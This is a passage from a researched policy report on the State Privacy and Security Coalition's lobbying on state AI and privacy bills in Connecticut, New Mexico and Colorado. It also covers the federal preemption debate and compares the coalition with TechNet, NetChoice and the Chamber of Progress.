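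Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted a stricter bill. Consumer Reports asked the committee to remove exemptions for whole industries, drop the exceptions to the right to appeal and let individuals sue. It also wanted companies to give people information before a decision rather than after. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, supported the bill's main transparency rules but warned that loopholes would let companies avoid them, and asked the committee to remove or sharply narrow several exemptions. EPIC had a similar worry about Connecticut's definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor". It wanted them tightened so that companies could not decide for themselves that the law did not apply, whereas SPSC's edit would have given companies another way to do so.

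SPSC's complaint that SB 2 was too broad had some independent support. The Future of Privacy Forum testified that the bill would be among the most extensive AI laws in the country and was much broader than the version the Senate had passed a year earlier. But other business witnesses were more accommodating than SPSC. The software company Workday supported the bill's framework and asked for changes. The Business Software Alliance wanted to align the rules on general-purpose AI with the European Union's, while SPSC wanted general-purpose models removed from the bill.

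In March 2025, the committee approved a revised bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It still covered integrators, so SPSC did not get that change. The bill later stalled, though SPSC was not the only reason. Governor Lamont's economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, had argued that the regulatory sections were unnecessary and might drive companies out of the state.

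### The advice to New Mexico

SPSC set out its general approach to AI in October 2025, when Chanes Martinez advised legislators in New Mexico, which had neither a comprehensive privacy law nor an AI law, to pass the privacy law first. He also told them not to copy the EU's AI Act and to study AI before regulating it, as Montana and Oregon had done with working groups.

He argued that privacy should come first because every AI system depends on data. Privacy law does address some of the harms. If an insurer's algorithm refuses someone a discount because of an error in their records, they can have the error corrected. A company that collects data to verify accounts cannot later use it to train an unrelated AI model without permission. Privacy regulators noted in a letter published by the California Attorney General that more than a dozen state privacy laws also let people opt out of automated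 processing that leads to decisions with significant legal effects.

Many other harms do not depend on the misuse of personal data. Hiring software trained on a company's past choices may rank women lower even if every applicant's data is accurate, secure and collected for a disclosed purpose. Virginia's privacy law, like most laws based on it, exempts job applicants' data. Anti-discrimination law may help a rejected woman, but she first has to find out that software ranked her, which SB 2 would have helped her do. Privacy law also does little about a chatbot that encourages a teenager to attempt suicide, or about someone who uses AI to make and share fake sexual images of a classmate.

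The case against the EU's AI Act was weaker. Chanes Martinez said the law was nearly 900 pages long, but the official text has 144. He also cited business investment, which grew by 6.8% in the euro zone between late 2021 and late 2024 and by 15.4% in the United States. The Act cannot explain those figures, because it came into force in August 2024 and most of its duties applied later. He offered them as evidence about Europe's broader regulatory model, but that model includes the EU's data protection law, which he praised American states for adapting.

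The advice to study first was better supported, because states were defining AI in incompatible ways. Chanes Martinez observed that the definition in Texas's law, also used in Iowa and Minnesota bills, might cover a spell-checker. He also cited Colorado as a warning. Its legislature passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205, in 37 days in 2024, and then had to postpone it.

He was less consistent about responsibility. He told the legislators that states disagreed on whether the company that builds an AI system or the one that uses it should be responsible for the results. He then described the division into developers and deployers as part of a "growing consensus" that accountability should apply at each link in the supply chain. Eight months earlier, SPSC had asked Connecticut to drop the category of integrator, which is one of those links.

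### The laws of 2026

Connecticut legislated without waiting for further study. Maroney's new bill, SB 5, became law on May 27, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Its rules on automated decisions were narrower than SB 2's, covering only employment. The version the committee approved in March required transparency when software is "a substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring and firing, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). The ranking software in the earlier example could fall under that rule even with a recruiter involved. Employers could also cite their anti-bias testing as a defense against discrimination claims.

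The committee's summary of the testimony lists NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA among the opponents but does not mention SPSC. A New England cable and telecommunications association asked the committee to cover only decisions made without a human in the loop, much as SPSC had the year before, but the approved version kept the "substantial factor" test. CT Mirror attributes the bill's passage partly to early support from Attorney General William Tong and to its overlap with the governor's own proposals. SPSC is also missing from the committee's summary of testimony on one of those proposals, SB 86, which included rules for chatbots.

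Colorado's legislature repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, passed on May 9, 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed it five days later. In *Colorado Legislature Doubles Back on Risk-Based AI Act*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe it as a more limited law focused on disclosure. According to DLA Piper (2026), SPSC's former law firm, the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing anti-discrimination law instead. It takes effect in January 2027.

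The repeal fits SPSC's warning about legislating too quickly. The replacement passed eight days after its introduction, but Reed Smith's *SB 26-189* (2026) reports that it drew on six months of work by a group Polis had convened. It is unclear whether SPSC took part, and a lobbying group's likely approval of a result is not evidence that the group caused it. The new law's scope also differs from what SPSC wanted in Connecticut. It covers technology used to "materially influence" an important decision, as quoted in Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), and software can do that even when a person makes the decision.

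Chatbots were the busiest area of state AI legislation. Early in the year, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 bills in 34 states. States including Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), most of these bills require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine. Some also restrict sexual content for minors or require a response when a user talks about self-harm.

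No known record ties SPSC to the passage or defeat of any of these bills. Maryland offers the best check, because it publishes witnesses' names and SPSC was lobbying there on privacy that February. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) for SB 827, a chatbot bill, lists TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the wireless industry's association, CTIA, as opponents. SPSC is not on that list, or on the lists for the House version and a separate companion chatbot bill. Its members may still have opposed the bills through other groups or in their own names.

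SPSC has also taken no known public position on bills about the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. New York and Illinois had enacted such laws by August 2026, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The closest SPSC came was its request to remove general-purpose models from SB 2, which would have helped Google and Meta, two members that build such models. But SB 2 was mainly about discrimination in decisions about individuals, so SPSC's testimony on it is weak evidence of how the coalition would respond to a bill on catastrophic risks.

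## Federal preemption, and how its role compares with TechNet, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress

A single federal law could replace much of what SPSC has negotiated in the states. SPSC's lawyers have said they would prefer one federal law to many state ones, which implies that the federal law would override state laws. But the coalition has taken no known public position on the main preemption proposals Congress has considered since 2024.

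### What SPSC has said and signed

SPSC's most recent statement on the subject is Chanes Martinez's testimony in New Mexico in October 2025. He recommended matching state laws "in the absence of a federal privacy law", but did not ask for a federal law or say what it should override. On AI, he quoted Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had signed the state's 2024 AI law while warning that consumer protections were "better considered and applied by the federal government". Chanes Martinez plainly approved of the warning, but he concluded from it that legislators should take their time.

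In the same testimony, Chanes Martinez argued against copying the EU's AI Act, partly because it depends on centralized authority and uniform rules, while the United States has a decentralized system. That argument is in tension with preemption, because a federal law that displaced state laws would also be centralized and uniform. He could consistently want national rules without wanting Europe's, but the testimony is not a call for preemption.

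SPSC is also missing from the main joint letters. In June 2024, 22 business associations told House leaders that the bipartisan American Privacy Rights Act would leave too many state laws standing, and they called "full preemption of state law" essential (United for Privacy, 2024). TechNet, a technology trade group that leads the United for Privacy coalition, signed the letter, as did NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. SPSC did not sign it and is not on the longer list of coalition members that TechNet published with it.

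In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. None of the four groups signed the June letter supporting the moratorium published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025). Their absence is weak evidence about their views, because nearly all the signatories were state and local chambers of commerce.

The SECURE Data Act, the House Republicans' 2026 privacy bill, drew broader support. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (2026) lists more than 50 associations, including TechNet, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. In June, TechNet and NetChoice also signed the Consumer Technology Association's *Letter of Support of H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* (2026), asking the committee to advance the bill. The Chamber of Progress did not sign that letter, and SPSC signed neither document.

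SPSC's members have been more outspoken than the coalition itself. NetChoice, an SPSC member, signed all three privacy statements. The online advertising association IAB, another member, signed the 2024 letter. Associations representing carmakers, retailers, and wireless and cable companies joined the April 2026 statement, and SPSC has members from all of these industries. These signatures do not commit SPSC, which may have said more in private.

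SPSC may be silent on preemption because it works in the states and its members have other associations to represent them in Washington. Politico's *The man quietly rewriting American privacy law* credits Kingman with reshaping national policy "without ever setting foot on Capitol Hill". SPSC might also find it awkward to negotiate a bill with a state senator while asking Congress to override it.

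### State laws as a federal template

Critics think SPSC's work in the states helps the case for federal preemption. Once many states have similar laws that industry can accept, supporters of a federal bill can present those laws as a national consensus and use the bill to override stricter state laws.

Supporters of the SECURE Data Act openly make the first part of this argument. Shuart wrote in *Business Roundtable Statement for the Record for Hearing* that 1,119 Democrats and 1,449 Republicans in 20 state legislatures had voted for the laws "used to develop" the bill. Fitzgerald (2026), EPIC's deputy director, replied in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* that the laws resemble each other because of Big Tech's lobbying power. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called the bill "assembled from industry-friendly state privacy laws", according to EPIC (2026).

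The two sides agree on where the bill came from but disagree about what the votes prove. The votes show that these laws had support in both parties, but they don't show that a legislator who voted for a modest privacy law in Iowa wanted to stop Maryland from passing a stronger one.

Kentucky is the clearest example involving SPSC of the sequence critics describe. Politico reported that Kingman worked to defeat a Kentucky senator's bill because it let people sue companies. Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator who had introduced a stronger bill, told Vermont legislators in 2024 that the state's Chamber of Commerce had opposed it, "informed by" large companies in SPSC such as AT&T and Amazon. Kentucky passed a weaker law. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Ashli Watts, cited that law to Congress as an argument for the federal bill (*Written Testimony of Ashli Watts*, 2026). Nothing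 in this sequence shows that SPSC planned the last step or helped write the SECURE Data Act.

The bill resembles what SPSC asks states to pass. It allows no private lawsuits and limits data collection based on the purposes a company has disclosed. Connecticut's attorney general called his state's similar rule an "exploitable standard" in an April 2025 report, which Fitzgerald quoted to the committee.

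The bill's profiling opt-out covers only "solely automated" decisions, a limit similar to the human-review edit SPSC proposed to Connecticut's SB 2. State attorneys general interpret this limit in *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026) to mean that any human involvement, however slight, would take a decision outside the opt-out.

In other respects the bill is weaker than the laws SPSC promotes. Chanes Martinez told New Mexico that companies should have to assess risky uses of data, and 19 of the 22 state laws that Fitzgerald counted require this. The SECURE Data Act does not require these assessments, nor does it make companies honor the browser opt-out that Connecticut and 11 other states require. It asks the Secretary of Commerce to spend up to three years studying whether such a tool is feasible. It is therefore fair to call the state laws a "template", but some of what critics dislike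 in the bill does not come from SPSC's recommendations.

### Compliance costs and the states' reply

Business groups mainly argue that complying with many different state laws costs too much. United for Privacy cited an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that failing to pass a preemptive federal law would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, of which small businesses would pay $200 billion. TechNet added that businesses with 50 to 249 employees spent an average of $1.5 million on privacy in 2023, up from $1.1 million in 2020.

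Neither figure measures what the differences between existing laws cost. TechNet describes the trillion-dollar estimate as the cost of a 50-state patchwork, but by TechNet's count only 20 legislatures had passed comprehensive privacy bills at the time. The spending figure does not separate the cost of following several laws from the cost of following any privacy law, including a federal one.

SPSC's success in the states further weakens the cost argument for preemption. Chanes Martinez counted 18 states with laws based on one national framework. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said the privacy patchwork was "not ideal" but had become "manageable" because the laws share concepts, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. State regulators made the same point against preemption in a 2025 letter covered by The Record's *Data privacy regulators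 lobby lawmakers*. If the laws are as similar as SPSC says, a company can comply with most of them at once, and much of the remaining cost comes from states with extra protections. Preemption would then save money largely by removing those protections.

Attorneys general and other officials from 17 states want federal privacy law to set a minimum that states can exceed, but the SECURE Data Act would stop states from going further. The attorneys general warned that this would leave privacy law "frozen in time" until Congress acted again. They cited California, which in 2013 extended its medical privacy law to software such as an app that stores a diabetes diagnosis. California could do this because the federal health privacy law allows states to add stronger protections. The signatories included the attorneys general of Virginia and Connecticut, the two states whose laws industry held up as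 models.

They also objected to how much state law the bill would override. It would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions, a phrase the Supreme Court has called "deliberately expansive". Fitzgerald's attached list of laws at risk includes the design codes of five states and Colorado's AI law. On the opponents' reading, the federal privacy bill could displace state rules in all three of SPSC's fields, though courts would have to decide how far it reaches.

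A federal floor would not give businesses the single standard they want, since they would still have to watch for states that exceeded it. Fitzgerald answers that a federal law stronger than today's state laws would give states little reason to add more until technology changed. Congress came closest to this with a 2022 bill that the House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 but that went no further.

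Both sides have compromised on preemption when they liked the rest of a bill. EPIC disliked the preemption clauses in the 2022 and 2024 bills but supported both because it thought the bills' rules were largely stronger than the states'. Business groups complained in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *APRA Coalition Letter* (2024) that the 2024 bill "undermines the harmonized data privacy legislation" of 15 states. They also wanted a federal standard, but evidently would not accept just any version. Two years later, more than 100 state and local chambers backed the SECURE Data Act, which would largely replace those state laws, as Bloomberg Government reported.

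### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has passed neither a general privacy law nor a law overriding the states' AI rules. The SECURE Data Act had a hearing on June 3, but House Republicans wrote it without Democratic support and it had no Senate companion then, according to LaCasse's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then. Democrats, who strongly opposed it in the subcommittee, won both houses in November.

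The proposed AI moratorium did worse in 2025. Opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, co-sponsored a five-year compromise and then turned against it, saying Congress should not block state laws before passing its own on children's safety and privacy. The Senate removed the moratorium from a spending bill by 99 votes to 1 (Center for American Progress, 2025).

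A milder version of the idea returned in June 2026, when a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The cost argument may be stronger for AI than for privacy, because states define AI in incompatible ways and Rossen doubted that their AI laws would converge as privacy laws had. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of AI laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

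### How the other three groups work

TechNet has offices in Washington, Sacramento, Austin, Olympia, Boston and several other cities (TechNet, 2024). It calls itself a bipartisan network of technology executives. It is a trade group with a reputation for testifying widely, which fits its record of opposing bills such as Maryland's 2023 design code and 2026 chatbot bill. It also leads United for Privacy, which gives it a federal role that SPSC has not publicly taken on.

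NetChoice, which represents online businesses, sues states over laws it considers unconstitutional. It sued to block California's design code, and SPSC quoted that case to legislators in Maryland and Minnesota. In 2024 an appeals court upheld only part of a judge's order blocking the code and sent the rest back to the judge. In March 2025 the judge blocked the whole law again. NetChoice is also challenging Maryland's code. The lawsuits give legislators a reason to take NetChoice's objections seriously, though they did not stop other states from passing codes.

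Besides suing, NetChoice testifies against state bills and campaigns for a federal privacy law. Its *American Privacy Rights Shouldn't Depend on a Zip Code* argues that hackers and data brokers exploit differences between states. That is a reason for a federal minimum, but it does not explain why states should be barred from exceeding it.

The Chamber of Progress, which has no connection to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, is a technology industry group that presents itself as center-left. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, used to work on policy at Google. Democrats are its natural audience, but it opposed design code and chatbot bills in Maryland and an AI bill in Connecticut, both states with Democratic legislatures. TechNet or NetChoice also opposed each of those bills. The group's politics may affect who listens to it more than what it asks for. It welcomed a Republican privacy bill in April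 2026.

| | SPSC | TechNet | NetChoice | Chamber of Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies and associations from many industries | Technology companies, through their executives | Online businesses | Technology companies |
| Issues | State privacy, children's safety and AI bills | State and federal technology policy | Online speech, children's safety, privacy and AI | Technology policy, including children's safety and AI |
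| Usual tactic | Edits and talks with sponsors | Testimony and joint letters | Lawsuits and testimony | Testimony aimed at Democrats |
| Public profile | Low | High | High, mainly through its lawsuits | Moderate |
| Compromise | Sometimes drops its opposition | Asked for changes to the 2024 federal bill | Fights design codes in court | Opposed SB 2, stressing its cost |
| Preemption | Prefers one federal law; silent on recent bills | Leads a campaign for full preemption | Supports it | Supports it in privacy law |

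SPSC and the Chamber of Progress both opposed Connecticut's AI bill, SB 2, but used different methods. SPSC sent line edits, while the Chamber of Progress estimated that complying would cost about $224 million. A committee can accept edits and keep its bill, whereas a large cost estimate is most useful to someone who wants to stop the bill altogether. The estimate also came from an opponent and covered only costs, so it is not enough to judge whether the bill was worthwhile.

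SPSC does not always negotiate, though. Its letters against design codes were much like a conventional trade group's.

### Shared members and separate roles

Carl Szabo, NetChoice's general counsel, told Politico that Kingman was "instrumental, and he is essential" to state privacy legislation, and that "it just doesn't happen without Andy." Szabo works alongside Kingman and is in a good position to know, but NetChoice also belongs to the coalition that Kingman represents as a lawyer.

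Charlie Fisher, the Oregon consumer advocate, called Kingman the "good cop" among industry lobbyists. Even without any planning, if TechNet or NetChoice rejects a bill outright, SPSC's edits look moderate and the sponsor has more reason to accept them.

Some evidence suggests a division of labor. NetChoice sues, while SPSC cites the resulting decisions to legislators and leaves the public campaign for federal preemption to others. But no known document shows the groups assigning one another these roles, and they often do the same work. All four groups, for example, opposed Maryland's 2023 design code.

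Overlapping membership could produce the same pattern even if nobody planned it. A company that pays dues to several groups gets a negotiator, a litigant and a federal campaigner. Privacy Security Academy (2025), reporting a discussion among state legislators, notes that trade groups with different names often have the same members, including Google, Amazon and AT&T. Companies also lobby for themselves. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma representative, said one technology company hired about 30 extra lobbyists to work on his privacy bill alone.

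This means that a legislator who hears objections from four groups may not be hearing four independent opinions. It also makes SPSC's own effect hard to isolate. If a committee removes a private right of action after SPSC, TechNet, NetChoice and the state's chamber of commerce have all asked it to, a researcher can't tell from the result which of them persuaded it. The Markup's combined count of lobbyists doesn't isolate SPSC's effect either. SPSC's line edits are easier to trace than general opposition, because a researcher can compare them with the next draft, but another group may have asked for the same change.
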